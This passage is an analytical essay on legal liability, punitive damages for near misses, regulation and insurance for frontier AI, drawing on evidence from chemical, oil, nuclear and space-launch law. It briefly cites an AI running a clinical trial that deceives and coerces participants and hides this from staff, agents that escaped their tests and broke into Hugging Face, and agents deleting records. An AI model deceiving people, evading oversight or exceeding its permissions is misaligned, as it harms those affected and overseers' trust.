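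Fear of bankruptcy could raise or lower spending on safety. Shavell's model counts only a company's current assets, but the owners of a bankrupt company may also lose its future profits. If these were worth another $1 billion to the developer with $300 million, an accident would cost its owners $1.3 billion, and they would pay for the safety work even under strict liability. Trout cites Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who find that this fear can make companies more careful than they should be if accidents are the main threat to their survival. If poor sales are the main threat, companies cut spending on safety instead. A startup that is losing money and racing better-funded rivals seems closer to the case where poor sales are the main threat.

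### Benefits that go to other people

The example so far assumes that the developer receives all the benefits of the release. Suppose the model also produces $20 million a year of benefits for people who never pay for it, such as patients who gain from cheaper medical research. The total benefit is then $55 million and the total cost is $50 million, so society gains from the release. The developer still loses $15 million under strict liability and cancels the release, but under negligence it releases the model.

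Ramakrishnan gives this as a reason to prefer negligence, which he considers more sensitive to such benefits. Weil replies that if AI research produces these benefits, governments should subsidise them directly through grants, tax credits or prizes. A subsidy of $20 million would make the release profitable, and the developer would still have to pay for the harm it causes.

Weil's solution of subsidizing useful projects is better in principle than excusing companies from damages, which helps dangerous products more than safe ones. But it depends on a legislature that can identify the right projects and pay them about the right amount. Without the subsidy, strict liability will stop some useful releases. Estimating how many would take empirical evidence that the model doesn't provide.

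### Charging for near misses

None of the rules so far deals with a catastrophe that no company can pay for. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes to charge developers for this risk in advance, through punitive damages. A court would award them when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done far more, even if the developer hadn't acted maliciously or recklessly. Part of the money could go to a fund for AI safety.

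Weil's standard example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from the staff. Some of the participants become seriously ill. The staff discover the deception, and they are lucky that the system revealed its willingness to deceive people while pursuing such a modest goal.

Suppose that, before release, a system had a 1% chance of causing a $50 million failure like this one and a 0.01% chance of causing a related catastrophe with losses of $1 trillion. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $100 million. A developer with $20 billion of assets would count only $2 million of that, because it can't lose more than it has.

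Weil wants the developer to count the whole $100 million. If courts can charge it only when the smaller failure occurs, which happens 1% of the time, the award has to be

$100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion

The developer has a 1% chance of paying $10 billion, which is 200 times the $50 million that the victims receive as compensation, so on average it pays for the risk it creates.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for dividing the charge among claimants:

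S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is the claimant's punitive award, and N is the expected loss from catastrophes that nobody could pay for. CP is the claimant's compensation, and CT is the total expected harm from the developer's conduct, counting only harm on a scale the developer could pay for. In the example, CP is $50 million and CT is 1% of that, or $500,000, so the ratio of CP to CT is 100.

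The final ratio measures how closely the failure is related to the catastrophe. If a precaution that halves the claimant's expected harm also halves the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If it cuts that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this value across all the failures that the developer could pay for. A developer would therefore pay more in damages when its system deceives people than when it has an ordinary software bug. The example has only one kind of failure, so EP and EA are equal, the ratio is 1, and the award is $10 billion.

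Weil is inconsistent about how to calculate CT. He defines it as expected harm, but then writes that estimating it means finding out how much harm the system has actually done. If CT were actual harm, it would be $50 million and the award only $100 million. The developer would expect to pay 1% of that award, or $1 million, for a $100 million risk.

His figures for the clinical trial have the same problem. He supposes that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and that the system had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. He would give each participant another $20 million in punitive damages, or $2 billion in all, which equals the expected loss from the catastrophe. The developer therefore pays for the full expected loss only if the trial was certain to fail. If the trial had a 10% chance of failing, the award would have to be $20 billion.

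#### Legal limits on punitive awards

American courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil argues that this requirement doesn't fit one of the main purposes of punitive damages, to deter conduct that ordinary damages deter too little. On AXRP he discussed work by Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky, who argue that punitive damages should make up for cases where a wrongdoer escapes liability. Courts haven't adopted that approach, and Weil doesn't expect them to adopt his. He thinks a legislature is more likely to remove the requirement of malice or recklessness.

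The US Constitution is harder to change. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation. It said few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. Nine times $50 million is $450 million, and a 1% chance of paying that much would give the developer an expected loss of $4.5 million, less than a twentieth of the risk it creates.

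The Court has sometimes allowed higher ratios. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld a punitive award of $10 million where the actual damages were $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. The case helps Weil less than it appears to, because in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court explained that the potential harm in such cases was harm to the claimant. It also held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not part of the lawsuit, and nearly all the victims of a trillion-dollar catastrophe would be people other than the claimant.

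Weil told AXRP that a statute might satisfy much of the Court's concern about fair notice, because developers would know about the awards in advance. But it would not obviously overcome *Williams*. A legislature could try to avoid that problem by making the charge a penalty payable to the state. Courts would then have to decide whether $10 billion was an excessive fine, which the Constitution also forbids.

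#### Awards that bankrupt the developer

The judgment-proof problem returns if the award is more than the developer can pay. The award is the expected catastrophic loss divided by the chance of a near miss, so an expected loss of $100 million and a 1% chance of a near miss lead to an award of $10 billion. A developer with $4 billion would then expect to pay only $40 million. If the developer can pay $10 billion, the proposal works fully for this expected loss only when the chance of a near miss is at least 1%.

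Weil recognises that the boundary between harms a developer can pay for and harms it cannot is uncertain. He told AXRP that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, although his article uses a boundary of $1 trillion. He would start with a low figure and raise it for any developer that shows it can buy more cover. Setting the boundary this way would help courts decide which risks to count in the punitive award, but the developer would still need enough money or insurance to pay it.

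#### Estimating the odds

The award also depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the chance of catastrophe was 0.001% instead of 0.01%, the correct award is $1 billion. If it was 0.1%, the correct award is $100 billion.

Weil answers that every policy on catastrophic risk, including a regulator's decision about which tests to require, depends on some estimate of the risk's size, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. He wants researchers to develop evaluations that estimate whether a model could cause particular catastrophes and how likely it would be to do so. The jury would then base its estimate on what a reasonable developer should have believed before release, rather than assume that the failure was always likely.

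He also argues that individual juries can be wrong as long as they are right on average. This is true only if the developer can pay the largest awards. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $2 billion or $18 billion. A developer with $10 billion pays an average of $6 billion, because it can't pay the last $8 billion of the larger award.

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested giving juries less freedom by using a fixed formula in which punitive damages rise with the number of warning signs on a checklist. Weil doubts that this would work, partly because many of the signs are matters of degree. For example, a system can be somewhat capable of improving itself.

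#### Hiding the small failures

A developer might respond by preventing near misses without making catastrophes less likely. Suppose it can spend $5 million on filters that cut the chance of the $50 million failure from 1% to 0.1% but leave the chance of catastrophe unchanged. Weil's formula is meant to make this spending unprofitable. Because the failure is now a tenth as likely, the award for it rises tenfold to $100 billion, and the expected charge is still $100 million.

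But a developer with $20 billion can't pay $100 billion. Its expected charge falls to 0.1% of $20 billion, or $20 million, so the filters save it $80 million at a cost of $5 million. The filters also remove the warnings that might have led someone to fix the system.

Weil told AXRP he worries that companies might eliminate the cases they could be sued for without solving the larger problem. His main reply is that the proposal doesn't require any near misses to occur, as long as developers expect them. A system may also be one of many similar versions, some of which would fail visibly, so its developer can't be sure of avoiding small failures. But he concedes that other policies are necessary for dangers that are unlikely to produce any warning. He sees no strong reason to think such dangers are typical, but there is little evidence either way.

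### Whether liability or regulation should lead

These difficulties are central to a debate that began in 2024. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that regulation before release should be the main way to govern frontier AI, with liability as a complement. Weil replied three months later that liability should come first and other policies should fill the gaps.

In the example, a regulator orders the developer to spend $10 million on safety and stops it from releasing the model if it refuses. The order doesn't depend on the developer's assets or require an accident to happen first. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider regulation an obvious way to deal with harms larger than a company can pay for. They add that judges who find the amounts unfair sometimes limit liability for very large losses, which would weaken deterrence even for a rich developer.

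Van der Merwe and colleagues also see advantages in keeping liability. A regulator may be slow or may listen too much to the industry, whereas a company would find it harder to influence courts in many states. Damages can make companies take more care to follow the regulator's rules, especially when violations are hard to detect, and can encourage them to do more than the rules require. Van der Merwe and colleagues are therefore wary of laws under which complying with regulations would always protect developers from liability.

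Weil's main objection is that the regulator needs to know the figures in the table before anyone has used the model. A rule requiring $30 million of safety spending wastes $10 million a year, and a rule requiring a test that doesn't work adds to the cost without reducing the risk. The developer knows more than the regulator about its own technology, and strict liability gives it a reason to use that knowledge. Weil doubts that any rules short of a ban on building very capable systems could guarantee their safety.

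Weil also compares liability with a tax, which economists often recommend for pollution. A government can tax carbon dioxide because every tonne does about the same damage, even though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. By contrast, he thinks two AI models of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are, but a victim can often identify the system that caused the harm. The attacks on Hugging Face and RubyGems suggest that he is too optimistic about identification, since neither victim initially knew whose agents were responsible.

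Weil concedes several other limits. Companies might move to countries with weaker rules, and a government might take over the most powerful projects. Private developers may be unable to protect their models from foreign intelligence services. Liability also doesn't cover some indirect effects. If one company publishes a model that helps its rivals catch up, and another company then cuts back on safety to stay ahead, a court will not hold the first company responsible for any accident the second company causes.

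The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Weil would let regulators decide how much insurance a developer needs before it can release a powerful model, an approach he calls a hybrid of liability and regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues would study strict liability for cases in which negligence is especially hard to prove. Liability has the stronger case as the main tool when a developer could injure strangers but can pay for the harm. Regulation has to play a larger role in preventing catastrophes unless courts can award damages for near misses within the constitutional limits and developers can pay them.

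In a February 2026 talk, Weil still defended liability as the "central pillar" of AI governance (Harvard College, 2026). Ramakrishnan prefers negligence but wants courts to change it. If a model does something that closely resembles a crime or a deliberate wrong, he thinks the victim should be able to take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. This would bring negligence closer to strict liability in cases like the Hugging Face break-in, though the jury could still find that the developer had been careful.

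Ramakrishnan also argues that liability alone is "in certain respects perverse". Society depends on frontier developers to discover what their models might do, but the threat of lawsuits can discourage them from investigating and from publishing what they find. He therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to have the power to check that developers are looking for risks and reducing them.

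Strict liability would weaken a developer's incentive to avoid investigating risks, but not its incentive to keep its findings secret. Awards for near misses would strengthen the incentive for secrecy, because a jury could use the developer's own research to help calculate a $10 billion award.

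## What liability has done in other dangerous industries

In theory, strict liability makes companies more careful if they can pay for the harm they cause. In theory, it also gives them a reason to leave dangerous work to companies that can't pay. Economists have tested both predictions, mostly in the American chemical and oil industries, where courts and legislatures have changed the liability rules several times since the 1970s.

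### Strict liability and chemical spills

The federal Superfund law of 1980 makes polluters pay to clean up the country's worst toxic sites, whether or not they were careless. Most states have similar laws for less serious sites, but the standard of liability varies. In 1987, 27 states imposed strict liability. By 1995, 40 did, and the rest required proof of negligence. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) used these differences to study spills.

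They counted the people injured in chemical spills at plants in every state and the District of Columbia from 1987 to 1995, an average of 13 per state each year. They then compared states, allowing for differences in manufacturing, mining and other characteristics, and the result depends on the method.

| Method | Injuries under strict liability, compared with negligence |
|---|---|
| Comparing states with similar industries | More than twice as many |
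| Allowing for permanent differences between states | About 40% more |
| Allowing for the reasons states adopted strict liability | About half as many |

States that had already suffered many spills and injuries were more likely to adopt strict liability, which may be why the simpler methods make it look harmful. To allow for this, Alberini and Austin first estimated each state's probability of having strict liability in a given year, using its past spills and injuries, industries, residents' education and other characteristics. They then used that probability, instead of the actual law, to explain injuries.

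The estimate that injuries would halve is fragile. A state with dangerous plants usually keeps them for years, so past injuries may predict current ones under any law, and the estimate may mix the effect of the law with the effect of the danger. Among states that already had strict liability, injuries fell by only about 10% over five years. The federal law also applied everywhere, so the study measures only the additional effect of state laws. In the published version, Alberini and Austin (2002) still conclude that strict liability makes releases rarer and less severe.

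In a simple comparison, states that could charge punitive damages to uncooperative polluters had about a third fewer injuries than other states. This result bears on proposals for punitive damages against AI developers, but it has the same problem as the other simple comparisons, because states did not choose this rule at random either.

### Shielding parent companies

A company can weaken the effect of strict liability by putting its dangerous plants in a subsidiary with few assets, since a parent company usually does not owe its subsidiary's debts. Superfund lets the government pursue the "operator" of a toxic site as well as its owner, but until 1998 federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent counted as an operator. Some courts required only that the parent controlled the subsidiary, or could have controlled it. Others required proof that the parent had abused the corporate form,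 for example through fraud.

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. A parent is now liable only if it itself helped to run the polluting plant or abused the corporate form. Appointing the subsidiary's directors and approving its budget are not enough. The ruling gave parents new protection in the regions that had used the broader tests and changed much less elsewhere.

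Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups of regions from 1994 to 2003, using the pollution reports that plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their sample covers 6,953 parent companies. The basic equation is

log(1 + pounds of ground pollution) = β × Bestfoods + controls

The pollution figure is for one chemical at one plant in one year. "Bestfoods" equals 1 from 1999 onwards for plants in the regions where parents gained protection, and 0 otherwise. The controls account for permanent differences between plants and yearly changes that affect a whole parent company or everyone who uses a particular chemical. β is the extra change in pollution, after these controls, at plants whose parents gained protection.

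Ground pollution at those plants rose by 5% to 9% relative to the others in the five years after the ruling. It did not rise at plants that had no parent company and so could not benefit from the ruling. Akey and Appel found no clear change in production or employment, but the affected plants became at least 15% less likely to make process changes that reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment. In Shavell's terms, care fell with no clear change in activity level.

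The response came mainly from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills, and from parents that were close to financial distress or already paying for clean-ups. The share of subsidiaries with a high-risk credit score also rose by about one percentage point, compared with an average of 4.3%. Parents may have deliberately left them with less money, but the growing risk of clean-up bills could also have worsened their scores. There was no statistically clear increase in closures.

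The pollution figure has a serious weakness. Nearly 85% of the observations are zero, and zero has no logarithm, so Akey and Appel add 1 to every figure before taking logs. An increase from 0 to 1 pound then counts as much as one from 1,000 to 2,001. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, reran the simplest version of the analysis on the same data with a Poisson model, which doesn't need this adjustment. The estimate of β changed from 0.047 to −0.050, which would mean that pollution fell slightly. But the new estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible with a fall of about 27% or a rise of about 25%, and anything in between, so it does not refute the original finding.

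Problems like this are common. *Non-Robustness and Publication Bias in Log-Like Specifications* (Fitzgerald, Adema and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 46 papers whose main conclusions rely on similar adjustments. Between 14% and 37% of the key estimates gained or lost statistical significance after modest changes.

The finding about process improvements is more secure because it is based only on whether a plant made one and does not use logarithms. The *Bestfoods* evidence that protected companies took less care is therefore stronger than the evidence of how much more they polluted.

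The ARCH Act raises the same question, since it covers parents that manage a frontier developer's daily work. A parent that only appoints the directors and approves the budget could escape liability, much as it can under *Bestfoods*, even though it decides how much the developer can spend on safety. Akey and Appel's results suggest that some parents shielded from liability this way would spend less on safety.

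### Leaving the risk to smaller firms

A company can also give dangerous work to an independent firm. In 1973 Allied Chemical subcontracted production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Alberini and Austin describe Kepone dust covering the plant's floor and emissions that occasionally stopped traffic nearby. The EPA fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company, which was worth $32 at the time, never paid.

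Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this pattern across the American economy. They studied hazards that make workers ill many years after exposure, which gives companies time to move their assets out of reach. Liability for these illnesses became stricter in the early 1970s, and they used data on new small firms from 1967 to 1980 to link this change to the arrival of small corporations in risky industries. They conclude, in a passage quoted in Brooks (2002), *Liability and Organizational Choice*, that attempts to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations in the country by roughly 20%.

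That is a very large effect to infer from the number of new companies, which does not show who hired them. Much else changed between 1967 and 1980, including federal regulation of workplace safety.

Alberini and Austin found a related pattern in their spill data. In states with strict liability, a 1% increase in the number of manufacturing plants with fewer than 20 employees was associated with a 1.24% increase in injuries, while the number of larger plants had no clear association with injuries. In negligence states, a 1% increase in the number of larger plants was associated with a 1.73% increase in injuries, while the number of small plants had no clear association. This could mean that large firms in strict liability states had handed over their most dangerous work to smaller firms. But a small plant can belong to a large company, and Alberini and Austin later noted that the number of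 small firms had not necessarily grown. Existing small firms may have taken on riskier work instead.

Large chemical groups also seem to keep dangerous work far from the parent company. The Strategic Management Society's *new study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes research on 7,400 businesses belonging to the 67 largest American chemical groups. Only 6% of their locations did pollution-intensive work, and the most polluting were usually far down the chain of ownership. These findings show how the groups are organised, but not whether they chose the arrangement to avoid liability.

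Brooks found that major oil companies, by contrast, carried more crude oil in American waters after liability for spills expanded than they had before, both in total and as a share of the trade. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress expanded liability for spills, and many states passed laws that allowed unlimited liability. Industry observers had predicted that these companies would leave shipping to operators with old vessels and little money.

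Brooks explains this through vicarious liability, under which a court can make one company pay for another's accident. If a contractor has a spill and can't pay the full damages, the oil company may have to pay the rest. In Brooks's example, an accident causes damage of 1,000 and the contractor has only 500. Outsourcing is worthwhile if the oil company's chance of having to pay the rest is below 70%. If the damage doubles to 2,000, that chance must be below about 57%. Higher damages can therefore discourage outsourcing if courts are reasonably likely to hold the oil company liable.

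The main difficulty with the oil evidence is that regulators tightened oversight of tankers at the same time. The major oil companies may have kept their ships partly because the new rules were easier for large companies to follow. Still, their behaviour is hard to reconcile with the view that stricter liability always pushes dangerous work towards firms that cannot pay damages.

### Research spending and suppliers

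Liability can also affect what companies invent. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturers with different expected liability costs, using data from 1980 to 1984, rather than studying a single change in the law. More liability went with more research and more new products when costs were low or moderate, but the effect was negative when costs were very high. For the average company in the sample, liability raised research intensity, or research spending relative to company size, by 15%.

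The link was stronger for research on products than on production processes, as would be expected if companies were redesigning products to make them safer. But the research could instead have led to the claims, because a company that does a lot of research may sell newer and riskier products.

The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have found that liability can both encourage and discourage innovation in medicine. When some American states limited the malpractice liability of doctors and hospitals, medical device patenting in those states fell on average relative to states that did not, especially in fields where malpractice claims were common. Doctors who worry less about lawsuits may have less reason to buy safer equipment. However, device makers sell across the country, so the law in one state is only a rough measure of the demand they face.

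Implants are the clearest case of suppliers withdrawing. Vitek, which made jaw implants containing DuPont's Teflon, went bankrupt in 1990 after many of the implants failed, and patients sued DuPont. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants added to suppliers' worries. DuPont and other large companies stopped selling materials for permanent implants because the market was too small to justify the legal risk. Galasso and Luo compared implants with other medical devices and found that implant patenting fell sharply. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not clearly change, so the damage to innovation appeared among their customers. Patents are an imperfect measure of what patients lost, since many inventions never become useful products.

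In 1998 Congress protected most suppliers of implant materials from suits over the implants. The ARCH Act would do something similar for AI by exempting cloud providers. Cloud providers earn much more from AI than DuPont earned from implants, so they would probably be slower to leave the market even without an exemption.

Insurers can also withdraw. Alberini and Austin cite a 1987 report by the US General Accounting Office in which insurers said that Superfund's liability standards had made pollution insurance harder to obtain. Some also argued that strict liability weakened the incentive to take care, because a careful company would still have to pay after an accident. But a careful company has fewer accidents, and other industry representatives told the same office that the standards had made companies more careful.

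### Applying the evidence to frontier AI

The richest AI developers resemble the oil majors more than they resemble a small pesticide maker. They have large assets and would be obvious defendants if a contractor running their models caused a disaster. If they expect courts to hold them responsible, they have a good reason to keep the riskiest work under their own control. A startup that could not pay for a serious accident, and has no parent company that would be liable for it, is in much the same position as the weak subsidiaries after *Bestfoods*.

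A frontier developer could not outsource a training run as easily as Allied Chemical outsourced Kepone production, because few organisations have the computers and staff to do one. It could more easily license a finished model to a small company that runs agents for customers. A law that made only deployers liable would encourage such licensing, whereas the ARCH Act would remove much of its benefit, because the developer would remain liable for a catastrophe no matter who ran the model.

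Economists will find it hard to measure the effect of AI liability as they measured Superfund's. A few developers release the same models across the country, so a strict law in one large state would probably change how they work everywhere, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Legislatures may also act after accidents, as the states did with chemical spills, so their laws could look harmful at first.

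Chemical companies facing strict liability could often use known precautions, such as better equipment and maintenance. AI developers still have to discover many of theirs, so Viscusi and Moore's finding that moderate liability encourages research may matter more for AI than the spill data do. But Viscusi and Moore also found that very high liability discourages research, and nobody knows how high it would have to be to discourage a frontier developer. They studied manufacturers in the early 1980s, whose products posed much more familiar risks.

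The evidence is weakest for catastrophes. A Superfund clean-up costs $43 million on average, which many companies can pay. But according to Akey and Appel, the EPA claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical and $3.6 billion from Asarco. Both companies filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of the money. An AI catastrophe could be hundreds of times more expensive. Even if strict liability halved the number of databases that AI agents delete, the risk of a catastrophe might stay the same.

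## Insurance, caps and government backstops

A company that goes bankrupt after an accident can't fully compensate its victims, and it probably took too little care beforehand. Compulsory insurance can help with both problems. The insurer pays the victims, and the company pays for its risk through yearly premiums instead of risking damages it could never pay.

### Premiums and care

The developer with $300 million of assets in the earlier example spends nothing on safety under strict liability, even though spending $10 million a year on it would halve the 4% chance of a $2 billion accident.

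Now the law requires the developer to insure against the whole $2 billion. If the insurer can see how careful the developer is, a premium that just covers expected claims is $80 million without the safety work and $40 million with it. The developer therefore spends $10 million on safety work to save $40 million in premiums. Safety work and insurance together cost $50 million, but the release would earn only $35 million a year, so the developer cancels a release that would have done more harm than good.

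The developer wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily. Without insurance, its careless release costs it only $12 million a year in expected damages.

If the insurer can't observe care and charges everyone $60 million, the developer skips the $10 million of safety work because it wouldn't lower its premium. The insurer soon has to raise the premium to $80 million. A flat premium can also create moral hazard, making a rich company less careful than it would be without insurance because the insurer now bears the loss.

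The premium only has to roughly reflect the developer's level of care. Here, any discount above $10 million, a quarter of the true difference in expected claims, is enough to make the safety work worthwhile. Partial cover can work too. If the insurer pays first and the developer's own $300 million remains at stake, more than $200 million of cover makes the safety work worthwhile, but it takes more than $950 million to make the developer cancel the release.

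Some evidence suggests that insurance and required financial security can reduce harm in practice. Trout cites an American study in which drivers who let insurers monitor them in exchange for possible discounts became 30% safer. He also cites the economist Judson Boomhower's study of Texas oil and gas producers after the state required them to post financial security. Some small producers, many with poor environmental records, left the industry, and pollution fell.

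The federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, by contrast, is financed mainly by a fixed tax on each barrel of oil, so a careful company pays as much per barrel as a careless one. Trout considers such funds reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

### Nuclear power

In the 1950s, American electricity companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now runs until the end of 2065. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025) gives the current figures.

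The operator of each site must first buy $500 million of private cover. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site. American Nuclear Insurers describes the $500 million as a lifetime limit for the site, not a yearly one. According to Trout, the pool employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and charges more where they find problems.

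If the damage exceeds $500 million, every reactor owner in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, that raises up to about $15 billion. Owners pay these "retrospective premiums" only after an accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that the charge is equal for all large reactors, so the owner of the damaged one pays no more than the rest. A court can add a 5% surcharge. The law also caps annual payments at about $25 million per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years.

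These layers total about $16.3 billion, which is also the cap on liability. If damages exceed the cap, Congress must consider whether to provide more relief, but it has not promised any amount.

The Act also channels liability. The operator's cover protects anyone who might be liable for the accident, including the reactor's designer and suppliers, so victims don't have to work out whose mistake caused it. After a serious enough accident, defendants must give up most defences, including that they took reasonable care.

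Claims from the worst American nuclear accident so far, at Three Mile Island in 1979, fell far below the cap, and no accident has yet reached the second layer. Insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and the insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, out of $140 million available at the time.

#### The value of the cap

A cap spares operators the cost of insuring against damages above it, and economists disagree about how much that is worth. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it at about $22 million a year per reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and got $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated around $600,000. The estimates depend on how often damages will exceed the cap, and there is almost no data on that.

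*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes a similar system for AI, notes that Price-Anderson has earned the government modest net revenue. This is weak evidence that the government charged enough, because an insurer of rare disasters makes money until one happens. The paper also describes the government as covering the third layer, but Congress phased out its indemnity for commercial reactors and is now obliged only to decide on relief for victims.

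#### Other countries

International nuclear conventions also make the operator strictly liable and free its suppliers from liability. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes the layers of compensation under the Paris Convention, whose members are mostly in Western Europe. The operator provides €700 million, the country where the plant is located adds €500 million, and the member countries jointly add €300 million. The United States belongs to a separate Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which would currently provide up to about $57 million for an American accident.

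Japan has never capped its nuclear operators' liability, but the state still bore costs from the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The operator could not pay what it owed, so the government created a fund to keep the company solvent while it compensated victims.

### Commercial space launches

Under section 50914 of title 51 of the US Code, a space launch company must buy liability insurance or show that it can pay for the largest likely losses, according to PolicyRisk's *Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*. The Federal Aviation Administration calculates this "maximum probable loss" for each licence. For harm to the public, it ignores accidents with a probability below one in ten million, and the required amount cannot exceed $500 million. The policy must also protect the US government, which may owe compensation under the Liability Convention.

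The government pays next, under section 50915. PolicyRisk's *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements* gives the limit as $1.5 billion above the required insurance, adjusted for inflation since 1989, or roughly $4 billion today. The government can pay only after Congress provides the money. It charges no premium for this indemnity and does not cover a licensee's wilful misconduct. The licensee must pay any loss above the government's limit, with no cap.

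The launch indemnity is temporary. Congress used to renew it for a year or so at a time, as Resources' *Space Launch Risk Redux* describes. It was due to expire in September 2025, but SpaceNews reported that the defence bill for fiscal year 2025 extended it through September 2028. President Biden signed that bill in December 2024, so the indemnity is still in force.

### A $20 billion AI accident

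The table applies the figures from each law to a hypothetical startup that can raise $5 billion and whose AI agent does $20 billion of damage to strangers. The figures include the maximum insurance requirement for a launch.

| Who pays | Nuclear layers | Launch layers |
|---|---|---|
| Liability insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Every company in the industry, in equal shares | $15.8 billion | Nothing |
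| The federal government | Nothing guaranteed | $4 billion, if Congress provides it |
| The startup, from its remaining assets | Nothing | $5 billion |
| Nobody, so victims bear the loss unless Congress votes extra relief | $3.7 billion | $10.5 billion |

Victims do much better under the nuclear structure than under the launch structure, where their unpaid losses would rise to $14.5 billion if Congress refused to fund the indemnity. But a wealthy developer would have much more reason to be careful under the launch structure, because it would pay $15.5 billion itself.

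The figures in the nuclear column also depend on having 95 contributors. Five frontier developers would each have to pay about $3.2 billion to raise the same amount. The startup could just afford that, but it would use up most of its assets, and another developer in the pool might fail.

### The AI insurance market in late 2026

Ordinary business policies used to cover many AI losses because nothing in them mentioned AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that insurance lawyers call this "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as libel) from a company's general liability policy if the harm arises out of generative AI. Another applies to injuries and property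 damage from a company's products.

*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen insurers increasingly file with state regulators to use these exclusions. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. However, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI.

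If the hospital and the developer both had policies with these exclusions, the patient whose allergy record an agent deleted might get no money from either insurer. Lawyers would argue over whether her injury "arose out of" the agent's action or the doctor's prescription. American courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the policyholder's favour, so the insurers might still have to pay.

Hugging Face's loss fits these policies poorly even without an exclusion, because the break-in caused no injury or physical damage. Professional policies for technology companies are a closer match. Trout writes that they might cover lawsuits by customers or others over a negligently built agent.

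#### After the July incidents

Marsh, a large insurance broker, has given the clearest public response to the agents that escaped their tests. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that such agents have raised doubts about whether existing policies cover losses like business disruption. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, opposed broad exclusions and said there had been "very limited claim activity to date". His colleague Nick Studer argued that it will often be impossible to separate AI from a loss's other causes. Brokers have a commercial interest in broader coverage, but Studer's point is a good one, because an exclusion for anything involving AI could eventually remove most of a business's coverage.

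Some companies see the gap as an opportunity. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco startup that raised $10 million in October. It plans to monitor every agent a customer runs, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk. This monitoring could let premiums closely reflect how careful each customer is. But $10 million would not pay for even one serious accident, so Harbor will need larger insurers behind it.

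Cover for catastrophes is much scarcer. Trout reports that existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Based on conversations with insurers in 2025, he expected a few of them to offer frontier developers up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. He thought the market would probably fail for cover much above $500 million. At those rates, $500 million of cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, at least 20 times what the same amount costs for a nuclear site.

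### Why AI is hard to insure

Insurers prefer to cover losses that are random, possible to estimate and limited in size, at a premium both sides can accept. Criteria like these go back to Baruch Berliner's work in 1982, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) applies them to AI.

Losses from autonomous AI systems are hard to estimate because there have been so few claims. Car insurers can study millions of accidents a year, and next year's drivers will behave much like this year's. But frontier AI developers replace their models quickly, and each new model may fail in different ways.

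Correlated losses are a deeper problem because insurers can't solve it by taking on more customers. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system that passes an entire run of defective products, so one mistake causes thousands of claims. A similar flaw in a popular model could affect customers in every industry on the same day.

Correlated losses can raise premiums greatly. An insurer that covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million loss in a given year, expects $100 million in annual claims. If the hospitals' losses are independent, claims will exceed $200 million less than once in 500 years. If all the hospitals use the same model and a single flaw would cause losses at every one, expected claims are the same, but the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion.

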